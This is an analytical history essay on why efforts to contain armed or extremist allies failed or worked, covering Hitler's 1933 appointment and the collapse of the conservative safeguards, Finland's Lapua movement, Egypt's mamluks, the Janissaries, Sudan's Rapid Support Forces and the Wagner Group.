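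Papen was negotiating with Hitler behind Schleicher's back. They met on 4 January at the Cologne house of the banker Kurt von Schröder. Schröder writes in *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting* that Papen suggested he and Hitler lead a government together. Hitler answered that Papen's followers could join a Hitler cabinet if they supported his policy, which included removing Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. Papen had wanted the chancellorship back when the talks began, but he gave up that claim in the following weeks, as Weimarer Republik's *January 1933* records.

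Both plans required Nazi ministers. Schleicher relied mainly on moderating the Nazis and did not intend to make Hitler chancellor. Papen, who was bitter at Schleicher for taking his job, was prepared to give Hitler the chancellorship and relied on surrounding him with conservatives. Each man could offer Hitler a way into government and had reason to fear that the other would do so first, so Hitler could wait for the better offer. He still needed a deal, because his party had lost two million votes in the November 1932 election and was short of money.

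### The safeguards of 30 January 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January. Hitler brought two other Nazis into the cabinet, Wilhelm Frick as interior minister and Hermann Göring as minister without portfolio and acting interior minister of Prussia. Eight conservatives or non-party men held the other ministries. Alfred Hugenberg, a press magnate who led the German National People's Party (DNVP), got economics and agriculture.

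| Safeguard | Intended effect | Main control assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Eight conservative ministers, three Nazis | Block radical measures in cabinet | Outnumbering |
| Hugenberg's party as coalition partner | Make Hitler pay for support in parliament | Dependence |
| Papen as vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia | Watch Hitler, and supervise Göring | Information |
| Papen's access to Hindenburg | Let conservatives obtain Hitler's dismissal | Reversal |
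| General Werner von Blomberg as defence minister | Keep the army loyal to the president | Reversal |

The conservatives had serious safeguards against Hitler. Papen's position in Prussia made him Göring's formal superior, and he had arranged to be present whenever Hitler reported to the president. Hugenberg also had some leverage. Ritthaler (1960) describes him as Hitler's only real negotiating partner under parliamentary rules, since Hugenberg could object to any later reduction in his own powers and threaten to leave.

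Hitler accepted almost all of this but insisted on new elections. According to Ritthaler, Hitler expected his party to win a majority, after which he would no longer need Hugenberg. Hugenberg saw the danger and objected until shortly before the swearing-in. Hitler promised him that the result wouldn't change the cabinet's composition, and Papen pressed him to agree. Berlin was full of rumours that Schleicher was about to launch a putsch, which Time's *GERMANY* called "doubtless untrue, but alarming". Hugenberg gave way, giving up the safeguard of the existing balance of seats for a promise he couldn't enforce.

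Blomberg was an even weaker choice. Hindenburg trusted him to keep the army out of Hitler's hands, yet Meissner testified that Blomberg was among those who had urged the president to appoint Hitler.

### How Hitler escaped them

The Nazis first took control of the Prussian police. Prussia contained about three-fifths of Germany's population, and its interior minister, now Göring, commanded its police. Papen had made this post available in July 1932, when as chancellor he deposed Prussia's elected government by emergency decree and put the state under a commissioner. Göring replaced police chiefs with men he trusted. On 17 February 1933 he told officers to use their firearms against the left and promised to protect those who did. Five days later he began enrolling some 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the SA and its smaller rival, the SS.

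Göring issued these orders openly, so Papen had the information he needed, and a supervisor with legal authority over Göring could have countermanded them. But the auxiliaries also included men from the Stahlhelm, the veterans' league led by the conservative labour minister Franz Seldte, and the police were attacking people whom Papen wanted out of politics too. His oversight could have worked only if he had been willing to protect Communists and Social Democrats from the state.

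Hindenburg had meanwhile dissolved the Reichstag and signed a decree restricting the press and public meetings. *Cabinet Discussion on Budget Priorities (February 8, 1933)*, minutes published by German History in Documents and Images, shows Hitler subordinating economic policy to rearmament. The conservative ministers and the generals shared that aim, so the cabinet's conservative majority had little reason to block him.

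The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February. The next day the cabinet approved the Reichstag Fire Decree and Hindenburg signed it. The decree suspended civil liberties, let the police hold people without trial and allowed the national government to take over the powers of the states. Karl Dietrich Bracher divided the Nazi takeover into stages, which Beck and Jones still use, and he ends the first stage at this point. Until then, the Nazis had been testing what the terms of Hitler's appointment would let them do. A chancellor had previously needed the president's signature for each new emergency measure, but this decree gave Hitler's government standing authority to arrest its opponents, which made Papen's access to Hindenburg much less useful.

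Before the election of 5 March, business leaders gave the Nazi campaign very large sums, although Hitler's appointment had mostly caught them off guard, according to a chapter by Peter Hayes that Beck and Jones summarise. The party had been short of money in December and might have depended on the conservatives for it, but now it had other donors. Even so, the Nazis won only 288 of 647 seats. The DNVP's 52 seats gave the coalition a narrow majority of 340, so Hugenberg's party still seemed necessary.

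The Nazis stopped needing Hugenberg's party for a majority when the government barred the 81 elected Communists from taking their seats. That left 566 deputies, and the Nazis had four more seats than they needed for a majority, which the election had not given them. Hugenberg raised no effective objection, although the measure destroyed his bargaining position. Over the following days, the national government used the fire decree to seize control of the states that the Nazis didn't yet govern. In Bavaria, as Beck and Jones recount, representatives of the governing Catholic party tried to negotiate an orderly transfer of power but met only delay, while Nazi violence reached even members of the state cabinet. On 13 March Hitler made Joseph Goebbels propaganda minister, breaking the promise about the cabinet that he had made to Hugenberg six weeks earlier.

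The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. To pass, it needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, finds good evidence in the Catholic Centre Party's internal discussions that Hitler's promises impressed its 72 deputies. Its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, also feared Nazi violence and believed that patriotic forces should unite. The act passed by 444 votes to 94. Only the Social Democrats voted against it, after a speech by their leader, Otto Wels.

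The arrests had already helped deprive the Centre of the power to defeat the act alone. If the Centre had switched sides, the act would still have had 372 of 538 votes, more than the 359 it needed. If the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had switched as well, it would have had only 353 and failed. However, 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats were absent, most of them in prison, in hiding or abroad. If they had been there to vote against it, the act would have needed 430 votes, and the Centre could have defeated it alone.

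Under Article 3 of the Enabling Act, the chancellor, instead of the president, signed the new laws into force. When Hugenberg had raised in cabinet the question of the president's role, Meissner replied that Hindenburg didn't need to take part. Under Article 5, the act would lapse in April 1937 or if another government replaced the existing one. A conservative could have read this as a guarantee that Hitler's powers depended on keeping the coalition together, but nobody had the means to enforce that reading.

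Papen lost his remaining hold on Prussia in April, when Göring became its minister-president. At about the same time, Hindenburg stopped insisting that Papen attend Hindenburg's meetings with Hitler. A personal relationship with Hindenburg was supposed to protect the conservatives, but Hindenburg had got used to Hitler, who could now use such a relationship too.

The Nazis turned next on Hugenberg. A study in APuZ (1960) divides the campaign against his party into three stages. First the Nazis attacked him while his party started to disintegrate, then came systematic agitation and the first bans on its organisations, and finally the government disowned him and the party dissolved itself. He resigned on 27 June 1933. In January his departure could have endangered the government, but by June the Nazis needed neither his votes nor his newspapers. No other conservative minister resigned with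 him, and Seldte had already joined the Nazi Party in April. Had anybody taken Article 5 seriously, they would have asked whether this was still the same government after Hitler lost his main coalition partner.

The conservatives made one organised attempt to reverse the arrangement, but not until seventeen months after Hitler became chancellor. By the spring of 1934 the SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, was talking of a "second revolution" and wanted to merge the army and the SA into a people's army. This alarmed the generals and property owners, and Papen's staff hoped to use that alarm to get Hindenburg and the army to act against Hitler. On 17 June Papen gave a speech at Marburg University, drafted by his adviser Edgar Jung, that criticised the regime's conduct and called for a "conservative revolution".

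On 30 June Hitler struck against both the SA and the conservatives. His men killed Röhm, Jung and Papen's press chief Herbert von Bose, as well as Schleicher and Strasser, the two people at the centre of the first taming plan. Papen was under house arrest during the killings. The army, which was supposed to make Hitler's dismissal possible, had supplied the SS with weapons and transport because it wanted to be rid of Röhm. Hindenburg sent Hitler a telegram of thanks. On 3 July the cabinet, which still included the conservative ministers, declared the killings lawful.

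Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, aged 86. Hitler took over the presidency, and Blomberg had every soldier swear an oath to Hitler personally. No one now had the legal right to dismiss him. That right had been a safeguard only while Hindenburg lived. He was already 85 when the arrangement began, and his friends seem to have made no provision for his death.

### Did the conservatives misjudge Hitler or agree with him?

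Much of the familiar evidence about what the conservatives believed comes from people speaking after the disaster. In the best-known story, recalled by a conservative opponent, Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, Papen boasts that within two months they will have pushed Hitler into a corner until he squeals. In another, Hugenberg confesses almost immediately that he has made the biggest mistake of his life, but this is hard to reconcile with his conduct over the next few months.

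Meissner and Schröder gave their accounts to Allied investigators after the war, and both had reasons to present themselves as bystanders. Meissner described himself as an observer who merely shared a taxi to one of the secret meetings, although other accounts place him among the advisers who accepted Hitler as chancellor. He said Papen won Hindenburg over by arguing that other right-wing ministers would restrict Hitler. This claim is credible mainly because it matches what people wrote at the time.

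Newspapers from the week of the appointment show that the belief in control was real and widespread. Press Association's *Hitler in Power*, a dispatch from Berlin dated 30 January, ran under a headline about "watchdogs upon Hitler". A few days later the New York Times, as quoted in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler Becomes Chancellor (February 2, 1933)*, described the cabinet as an "ingenious device" for watching him. *New Cabinet of Germany*, a report of 31 January, predicted that the coalition would probably prevent an undiluted Nazi programme. It also predicted that Hitler would get authority to dissolve the Reichstag and hold an election, which was the weakness in the arrangement.

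These reports establish what observers expected. Historians disagree about what Papen or Hugenberg would have accepted if the checks on Hitler failed, and the reports can't resolve that question.

Some writers attribute Hitler's appointment to misjudgement. Brecht (1967), in *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen*, blames "political folly" and dilettantism, and rejects the charge that the conservatives meant to give Hitler total power. Brecht had been a senior official in the Prussian government that Papen deposed, so he had no obvious reason to be kind to them. Henry Turner also focuses on the errors of a small circle of men. He argues that the Nazi Party was close to collapse until Papen met Hitler on 4 January, and that Schleicher could have prevented the appointment even after that meeting if he had acted.

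Fritz Fischer put more weight on common aims, describing an "alliance of elites" that had existed since before the First World War and turned to Hitler for help in destroying the republic. Turner doubts that this alliance existed in the form Fischer described. Hans Mommsen thought that the conservatives had let themselves be duped into thinking they could control Hitler, but he objected to accounts centred on Hitler because they excused too many other Germans. Heinrich August Winkler stresses that Hindenburg's circle chose Hitler when it had other options.

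Levitsky and Ziblatt distinguish two explanations for why established politicians hand power to an authoritarian. The politicians may wrongly think they can control him, or his programme may overlap enough with theirs to make him preferable to the alternatives, which the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff calls "ideological collusion". Better safeguards might have worked in Germany if the problem was misjudgement, but no safeguards would have been enough if it was collusion, because the people holding them would not have wanted to use them.

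Both explanations seem partly right, judging by what the conservatives objected to and when. They accepted the shooting order, the fire decree, the exclusion of the Communists and the Enabling Act, all of which hurt the left first. If Schröder's account is accurate, Hitler had told Papen about part of this programme in advance. Their serious objections came when the Nazis attacked conservative organisations and when Röhm threatened the army and private property. They wanted the earlier measures and thought they could stop Hitler from going further, but those measures removed the laws, parties and institutions they would have needed to stop him.

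The same evidence counts against the possible defence that they had no other choice. Schleicher's emergency plan was available in January, though it was hardly democratic, and Meissner called it a transformation into military dictatorship. In Capoccia's survey of 22 European regimes that were broadly democratic around 1920, only Italy and Germany fell to an extremist party from outside the establishment. In ten others, members of the existing elite suspended democracy themselves, often to keep extremists out. Excluding Hitler might have produced another such authoritarian government in Germany. It would also have carried some risk of civil war, which Papen used as an argument for appointing him.

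### Finland: concessions, then suppression

Finnish conservatives started with a similar belief, but they had rather more sympathy for the movement involved. The Lapua movement grew out of an attack on a Communist youth meeting in Lapua in November 1929. Many people on the White side, which had defeated the Reds in the 1918 civil war, thought parliament had wasted the victory. Vares (2020), in *From allies to opponents. Conservatives facing fascism in Finland in the 1930s*, finds that the conservative National Coalition Party wanted the movement as a junior partner and excused its violence, which included three political murders and about 250 kidnappings. The kidnappers typically drove their victims towards the Soviet border.

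The government gave the movement most of what it asked for. In July 1930, about 12,000 supporters marched through Helsinki in imitation of Mussolini's march on Rome, and ministers received them (Silvennoinen 2015, *'Home, Religion, Fatherland'*). By the end of the year, parliament had passed laws that shut the Communists out of politics. The conservatives gained seats, and one of their heroes, Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, became president in early 1931.

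Many sympathisers turned against the movement after activists kidnapped K. J. Ståhlberg, Finland's first president, and his wife in October 1930. In February 1932 armed supporters broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and called for a national uprising. President Svinhufvud used emergency powers from the anti-Communist laws against them. The army and most of the Civic Guards, a large volunteer militia, stayed loyal. The rebels went home after Svinhufvud gave a radio address, and the government banned the movement.

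The most important difference from Germany is that the Finnish government had not given Lapua a ministry or a police force. It had bargained with the movement more than it had absorbed it. When the two sides broke, Lapua had to challenge the state from outside, with a few hundred men at Mäntsälä and leaders who were drinking heavily. Hitler's followers didn't need an uprising in February 1933, because Göring could issue orders to the police.

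Capoccia emphasises two other differences, the first being the choices of what he calls "border parties". These are the mainstream parties next to the extremists, which can either join the democratic centre against the extremists or leave it to ally with them. In Italy and Germany important parts of these parties defected, mistakenly believing they would lead the new alliance. In Finland most non-socialist parties, above all the Agrarians, moved away from Lapua after 1931. The second difference is the conduct of the head of state. Svinhufvud was a right-wing nationalist who had benefited from the movement, so his politics alone don't explain why he acted against it and Hindenburg didn't act against Hitler. It probably helped that Svinhufvud's own side was already governing and that the army chief, Aarne Sihvo, resisted pressure from officers who sympathised with the rebels.

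Timing also helped the Finnish moderates, who had little further use for Lapua's violence because they had already got the ban on Communist activity by 1931. German conservatives brought Hitler into government before they had got what they wanted from him. Electoral support mattered too, because Hitler had a third of the electorate, while the entire Finnish right had less than a fifth.

Finnish conservatives also misjudged their ability to control extremists. After banning Lapua, Svinhufvud tried to create a law-abiding nationalist movement under his own control, but his allies lost it to radicals less than a month after its founding convention. The movement became a party, the Patriotic People's Movement (IKL). In 1933 the National Coalition formed an electoral alliance with it, expecting to be the senior partner. The joint list won 32 seats, down from 42, and 14 of the winners then formed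 a separate IKL group, leaving the conservatives with 18. Their mistake was close to Papen's, but their partner was a newcomer that did not control the police, and the election loss gave them a chance to learn from it. J. K. Paasikivi took over the National Coalition in 1934 and expelled the radicals, using Hitler's destruction of his conservative partners as a warning. Finland is therefore not a fully independent test, because its conservatives already knew what had happened in Germany when they made their final choice.

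Capoccia finds the same pattern in Belgium, where the fascist-leaning Rex party won 11% of the seats in 1936. Some Catholic politicians wanted a right-wing bloc with Rex, but their leaders kept the Catholic party in a centrist coalition that King Leopold III helped to form. Rex collapsed at the next election. In Czechoslovakia, President Tomáš Masaryk allowed a Sudeten German nationalist party to stand in 1935, partly because he expected parliament to moderate it and thought the government could ban it later. The party won more votes than any other, and a ban became far harder to contemplate. The rest of the elite stayed united against it, and democracy lasted until the Munich agreement of 1938 enabled Germany to dismember the country.

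Five countries are too few to separate the effects of elite unity from those of the extremists' strength. The two are also connected, because a party with a third of the vote is a more tempting ally than one with a tenth. Among the democracies that survived in Capoccia's study, extremists of all kinds together held around a third of the seats in Finland and Czechoslovakia at their peak, but none of the surviving democracies faced a single extremist party as large as Hitler's.

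## Armed forces taken into state service: Egypt's mamluks, Sudan's Rapid Support Forces and Russia's Wagner Group

Mussolini and Hitler had private armies, but neither could expect to beat the regular army, so each needed a government post before he could use the state's forces. In other cases, rulers take in an armed group because it can already fight. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought slave soldiers called mamluks. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019, turned militiamen into an official force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The Russian government paid the Wagner Group, a private military company, to fight in Ukraine and elsewhere.

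These rulers all faced the guardianship dilemma. Egypt's sultans tried to raise soldiers who had nobody else to be loyal to. Bashir played his militia off against the army, and Vladimir Putin relied on Wagner's dependence on the state for most of its money and ammunition.

### Egypt: soldiers without families

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, had good reasons to distrust ordinary soldiers. He belonged to the Ayyubids, Saladin's family, whose members ruled rival cities in Egypt and Syria and often fought one another. An officer with relatives and land could usually find another prince to serve. Most of al-Salih's troops deserted him in 1239, shortly before a cousin took him prisoner. He became sultan only because the previous sultan's officers had turned against their master.

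Al-Salih therefore bought mamluks in large numbers. Most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Mongol invasions had put many captives on the market. Dealers brought non-Muslim boys, because Islamic law forbade enslaving free Muslims. Instructors converted the boys, kept them in barracks and taught them to ride and shoot. When they finished training, their master freed them and gave them horses, weapons and pay. By then a mamluk owed his religion, profession and freedom to one man and lived far from his own relatives. Al-Salih housed his most important regiment on an island in the Nile, and its members became known as the Bahri mamluks, from an Arabic word for a sea or great river.

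The sons of mamluks were free-born Muslims and normally couldn't join their fathers' regiments, so each ruler had to buy new recruits. In principle, this prevented the kind of hereditary military nobility that troubled the kings of France.

The boys had lost their families, but those who trained together and were freed by the same master treated one another as comrades for life. They also owed their gratitude to al-Salih personally, so his heir would inherit the regiment but not necessarily its loyalty. Turkish slave soldiers had already shown this danger in 861, when they murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq.

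### How the mamluks came to choose the sultan

In June 1249 King Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army and took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih, already ill, died on 22 November while his army faced the invaders. His son Turanshah was at Hasankeyf, in what is now south-eastern Turkey, because al-Salih had not trusted him and had kept him out of Egyptian politics.

Al-Salih's wife, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of the army's commander, Fakhr al-Din, and the two kept issuing orders in his name. Faris al-Din Aktai, who commanded the Bahri mamluks, went to fetch the heir, Turanshah. In February 1250, before Turanshah arrived, the crusaders surprised the Egyptian camp and killed Fakhr al-Din. The Bahri mamluks then trapped the leading French knights in the streets of Mansura and destroyed them. Turanshah reached the army later that month,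 just after his father's slave soldiers had saved it.

The Egyptians captured Louis in early April. Turanshah gave important posts to followers he had brought from Hasankeyf and demanded his father's treasure from Shajar al-Durr. Chroniclers also say that he slashed at candles with a sword while drunk, naming the Bahri officers he would treat the same way. This story may be unreliable, because many of the chroniclers lived under mamluk rulers, who had an interest in making the murdered sultan look dangerous. A group of Bahri mamluks killed him on 2 May.

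The mamluks fought for the dynasty while a crusading army threatened everyone, then turned on it less than four weeks after Louis's capture ended the threat. McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict this, but Turanshah's appointments, which he made during the same few weeks, are an equally good explanation.

The officers then made Shajar al-Durr sultan and gave command of the army to Aybak, another of al-Salih's mamluks. Ayyubid princes in Syria refused to recognise her, and the caliph in Baghdad objected to a woman ruler, so Aybak replaced her at the end of July. Five days later the officers installed al-Ashraf Musa, a child from the Ayyubid family, as sultan, while Aybak kept the real power. The mamluks now ruled in the name of the dynasty that had bought them, an arrangement much like Selznick's formal co-optation.

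Aybak soon had trouble with the Bahri regiment too. In 1254 he had Aktai killed, many of the regiment fled to Syria, and he removed the child sultan. One of the exiles, Baybars, took the throne in 1260, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. They defended the country very well against both the Mongols and the crusaders, but the Ayyubid family, which had bought the regiment, lost the throne.

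Al-Salih's belief that the mamluks depended on him was reasonable while he lived, because he paid them and they had no mines or foreign patrons. But they developed an organisation that could act without him. Their personal loyalty was a safeguard that ended with his death, as Hindenburg's right to dismiss Hitler ended with Hindenburg's.

The Ottoman sultans used a similar method for the Janissaries, an infantry corps that dated from the fourteenth century, but it became less effective over generations. Officials took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted and trained them, and at first forbade them to marry. Later Janissaries married, enrolled their sons and took up trades in the towns, so they acquired the relatives and private income that the method was designed to deny them. The corps grew from about 13,600 men in 1574 to 135,000 in 1826, although many on the rolls collected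 pay without serving. Sultan Osman II was deposed and killed in a Janissary revolt in 1622, amid rumours that he planned to replace the corps, and the Janissaries deposed Selim III in 1807 after he had built a rival army. Mahmud II, who came to the throne in 1808, spent years promoting loyal officers and winning over the artillery before he announced a new corps in 1826. The Janissaries revolted, and on 15 June his gunners bombarded their barracks. The government killed at least 6,000 and abolished the corps.

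### Sudan: from militia to official force

Bashir needed soldiers he could afford. When the International Monetary Fund pressed some African leaders, including Bashir, to cut spending, they sold state assets and contracted ethnic militias to fight for them (Lechner, 2025, *A History of Outsourced Violence*). When non-Arab groups rebelled in Darfur, Sudan's western region, in 2003, the government gave Arab militias money and weapons. These militias, which became known as the Janjaweed, committed mass atrocities against non-Arab civilians.

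Using militias also let the government deny responsibility for abuses, but militia leaders sometimes undermined these denials. According to Small Arms Survey's *Remote-control breakdown* (2017), prominent commanders such as Musa Hilal said openly that they had acted on government orders, and asked for more official status. That status can bring a militia leader salaries and legal protection, and it makes it harder for the government to disown him later.

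The government created the RSF in August 2013, mostly from militiamen accused of war crimes in Darfur. Its field commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader and militia leader known as Hemedti. The formal supervision looked reasonable. According to a Human Rights Watch account reproduced in *Biographical notes on Lt General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo aka Hemeti* (Reeves, 2019), Hemedti reported to a general of the National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS) in Khartoum, the capital. NISS also issued his men NISS identity cards, which gave them immunity under a 2010 security law. In January 2014 a constitutional amendment gave the RSF "regular force" status. Over the next two years, the RSF and the army greatly weakened the main Darfur rebel groups, so the government got the fighting force it wanted.

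Bashir also wanted a counterweight to the army. Soliman and Baldo (2025), in *Gold and the war in Sudan*, find that his regime divided lucrative partnerships with foreign investors between the army's companies and those of RSF commanders, so that each force kept the other in check. These partnerships gave both forces a reason to value Bashir, but also businesses that would outlast his rule.

### The 2017 law and the money behind the RSF

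The RSF's place in the state was still unclear when parliament passed a law on it in January 2017. The army had complained about the force's indiscipline, and Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese parliament passes RSF Act integrating militiamen in the army* (2017) reported that the army backed the law in the hope of controlling the RSF's 30,000 men. Hemedti had reportedly protested against integration because he would lose autonomy and financial advantages. After the vote, he said that under the law his men had "become a semi-autonomous force", and he talked of adding air and naval units.

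The law gave some support to both readings, because it placed the RSF under the Armed Forces Law but also under the president's direct command. It let the president appoint the RSF's commander. Dabanga's *Draft bill to give Sudanese President sway over RSF militia* reported that he could also merge the force with the army when required. Some members of parliament objected that the law didn't clearly put the RSF under the army or the defence minister. The minister replied that there was nothing unusual about a force answering to the commander-in-chief.

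Hemedti's account of what he had gained shows how a formal step towards control can weaken it in practice. He said that moving his men between areas had previously required meetings between NISS and the army, but that they could now reach the Libyan border within 24 hours. Those meetings had given both organisations advance notice of where he was going.

The RSF's income grew in the same year. Sudan had lost two-thirds of its oil revenue when South Sudan became independent in 2011, and gold replaced oil as its main source of foreign currency. Most Sudanese gold comes from small-scale miners spread over a large area, so armed men can take a share of it much more easily than they could of oil, which comes out of pipelines that a government can watch. Soliman and Baldo cite estimates that traders and officials smuggled 50–80% of the country's gold abroad before the war.

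In 2017 the government tried to merge Hilal's militia, the Border Guards, into the RSF. The dispute ended with Hilal's arrest in November. According to Lechner, the state then gave his mining assets to the RSF and allowed Hemedti to sell gold. The government had broken Hilal's unruly militia, but in doing so it made the RSF much richer. allAfrica's *Sudan* links the RSF's "real autonomy" from Bashir to its capture of Jebel Amer, a gold-rich part of North Darfur, that same year.

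The force also earned money abroad. Bashir turned to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2015, when both wanted troops for their war in Yemen, and up to 40,000 Sudanese fighters served there. Hemedti profited as a recruiter and made his own connections with the UAE. By 2019 he had a network of front companies and had bought almost 1,000 pick-up trucks of a kind fighters can easily fit with machine guns, according to documents in Global Witness' *Secret documents reveal financial network supporting Sudan’s most powerful militia* (2019).

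According to Dabanga's *New report alleges ‘RSF conflict gold links to UAE firm’*, Hemedti claimed that year to have deposited $1 billion with the central bank. The figure is his own and may be wrong. But if it was even roughly right, the state had begun to rely on the RSF for cash, and a threat to stop paying the RSF's salaries would have had little effect.

### Two coups

Mass protests against Bashir began in December 2018. He had reportedly called Hemedti "my protector", a pun on the commander's nickname. In April 2019 Hemedti joined the generals who overthrew him, and became deputy head of the Transitional Military Council under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. This closely fits Paine's argument about armies that stand aside, because Hemedti had every prospect of doing well under the next government. Playing two forces against each other protects a ruler from a coup by either one, but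 not if both turn against him.

In July 2019 the new council removed Article 5 of the 2017 law, which had placed the RSF under the Armed Forces Law. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan dissolves paramilitary RSF, abolishes its controversial law* (2023) says this in effect made the RSF an independent force. Burhan therefore gave up one of the army's few legal claims over the RSF while he and its leader, Hemedti, were resisting civilian demands for power. According to Sudan Tribune's *Divergences over RSF’s integration timeline delay security workshop recommendations* (2023), many officers were angry, and military intelligence stopped several coup attempts by opponents of a parallel army.

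In August 2019 the generals agreed to share power with civilians under a reforming prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. His government wanted state-owned companies, including those linked to the military, to be independently audited and brought under the finance ministry. Soliman and Baldo consider this threat a major factor in the coup of October 2021, when Burhan and Hemedti removed Hamdok. The army and the RSF could still act together against civilians who wanted to inspect their finances.

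Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) got on badly once Bashir was gone, with nobody above both forces to divide the gold business between them. RSF commanders secretly invested in several large gold-processing companies and quickly expanded their production and trade. Alarmed, army commanders increased their own production, and at least two divisional headquarters let businessmen extract gold with cyanide on military land.

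### Two years or ten

In December 2022 Burhan, Hemedti and a coalition of civilian parties signed a Framework Agreement for a return to civilian rule. It provided for the RSF to join the regular army but left the details for later. Chatham House's *Resolving Sudan’s crisis means removing those fighting* (2023) identifies this merger as the main obstacle between the two generals. The army's general staff wanted the merger to take two years, while Hemedti wanted ten, to keep his influence and counterbalance the army.

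Representatives met in March 2023 to settle the plan, and the army's delegation walked out of the closing session. An RSF official told Sudan Tribune that Burhan had already signed a draft with the ten-year period. A senior military official complained that the workshop had ignored the army's proposals, which also included an end to recruitment and an early return of the RSF to army command. A five-year compromise, which The New Arab's *The deadly power struggle between Sudan's rival generals* attributes to UN envoy Volker Perthes, satisfied neither side.

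The two generals couldn't compromise on the length of the merger because it determined how long the RSF could still defend itself if the army cheated. Suppose, for illustration, that the RSF would have a 50% chance of winning a war when the merger began and a 10% chance when it ended, with its strength falling evenly in between.

| Length of merger | Who proposed it | RSF's chance after one year | RSF's chance after two years |
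|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Army | 30% | 10% |
| 5 years | UN envoy | 42% | 34% |
| 10 years | RSF | 46% | 42% |

Under the army's timetable, the RSF would lose most of its bargaining power before it could find out whether the army was keeping its promises about rank, pay and prosecution. The RSF's timetable would leave the army beside a rival nearly as strong as before for years, and the rival might use the time to grow. The proposed ban on recruitment was probably meant to prevent such growth. Because of the same commitment problem, each side had reason to fear the other's schedule even if both sincerely wanted a single army.

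The army's spokesman said on 2 April that there would be no final agreement without a clear schedule for integrating the RSF. "We cannot have two armies in the country," he added (Sudan Tribune, *No agreement without clear schedules for RSF integration*, 2023). By then the two sides were also arguing over the "command and control" of the committee that would oversee the merger (Africanews, *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt*, 2023). They missed the 11 April deadline for forming a civilian government, and fighting broke out in Khartoum four days later.

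The merger dispute did the most to bring the two forces to that point, but nobody has established what set off the shooting. Rift Valley Institute's *Sudan Rapid Response Update 1* (2023) says that the talks on security reform sharpened tensions but that the immediate trigger "remains unclear". Both sides had been moving troops. Lechner reports that Hemedti had spent the preceding months recruiting allies from other communities in and around Darfur, which could have been preparation for war or for harder bargaining. Soliman and Baldo put more weight on competition over gold. The two explanations are compatible, because an RSF under army command would have struggled to keep its mines.

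### The war since April 2023

Burhan used nearly every legal power a host has over an absorbed force, but only after the fighting had started. Within days the government declared the RSF a rebel force and suspended its soldiers' pay. In May Burhan froze the RSF's bank accounts and dismissed Hemedti as his deputy on the ruling council. In September he formally dissolved the force and repealed the 2017 law, and the central bank ordered the seizure of the funds and assets of 22 affiliated companies. A senior RSF official told Sudan Tribune that Burhan had no authority to do any of this.

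These measures could not stop a force with its own gold and foreign suppliers. Lechner says a field hospital that the UAE built in eastern Chad was cover for sending weapons to the RSF. The UAE denies arming the RSF. ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, argues that the RSF's power rests on several connected illicit businesses, including gold smuggling and extortion, and that sanctions alone won't break it. But The Sentry (2025), an American investigative organisation, finds that sanctions and business failures closed several of the Dagalo family's firms and pushed the RSF back to its core business of exporting gold from Darfur to Dubai.

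The army recaptured greater Khartoum in May 2025. On 26 October 2025 the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last base in Darfur, and in February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said the killings there bore hallmarks of genocide. In November 2026 the army claimed a series of gains in Kordofan, the region between Darfur and the capital, but the capture of one town there had not been independently confirmed when The Rio Times published *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026). Later that month, Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) described slow army advances in the west and small RSF gains in the south-east. On 3 December, The Rio Times' *Fewer Than 70,000 Remain in El Fasher, Sudan* (2026) reported that the RSF still held the city and had set up a parallel government.

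Neither side looked close to winning at the end of 2026. Burhan had repeatedly rejected ceasefire proposals, and Hemedti had not clearly committed to the plans on offer, although the UN hoped to hold talks with the RSF before Christmas, according to The National's *Talks with RSF on transition to civilian rule in Sudan expected within* (2026). The war had displaced more than 14 million people, and nearly 20 million faced hunger. On 2 December the UAE left the US-led group trying to arrange a truce.

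### Russia: an army that did not officially exist

Yevgeny Prigozhin, Hemedti's Russian business partner, went through a similar dispute two months after the war in Sudan began. He had become rich through catering contracts with the Russian state, and he financed and led the Wagner Group from its founding in 2014. Lechner reports that Prigozhin invested in Hemedti's businesses with encouragement from the UAE, and that Wagner gave the RSF material support in 2023.

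Wagner began as a way for the Russian government to fight in eastern Ukraine and Syria without admitting its involvement. Wagner was less fully absorbed into the state than the RSF because private military companies had no legal standing in Russia. The state could disown Wagner or prosecute its members at any time, which probably seemed a useful means of control.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian government was short of infantry and wanted to avoid conscripting more men. From that summer, Prigozhin toured prisons and offered convicts pardons in return for six months at the front. He recruited about 40,000 of them, and Wagner grew from roughly 8,000 men in April to about 50,000 by the end of the year. It used them in the long battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, where casualties were very heavy.

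Wagner depended heavily on the state. Putin later said the government had paid it about 86 billion roubles (around $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. The defence ministry supplied its ammunition and could cut it off. Prigozhin had his own money from mining and security deals in Africa, but he could hardly use it to buy artillery shells on the scale that the battle for Bakhmut required. He also had commanders personally loyal to him and a large audience on social media, where he became one of the few people in Russia who could openly insult the army's leaders.

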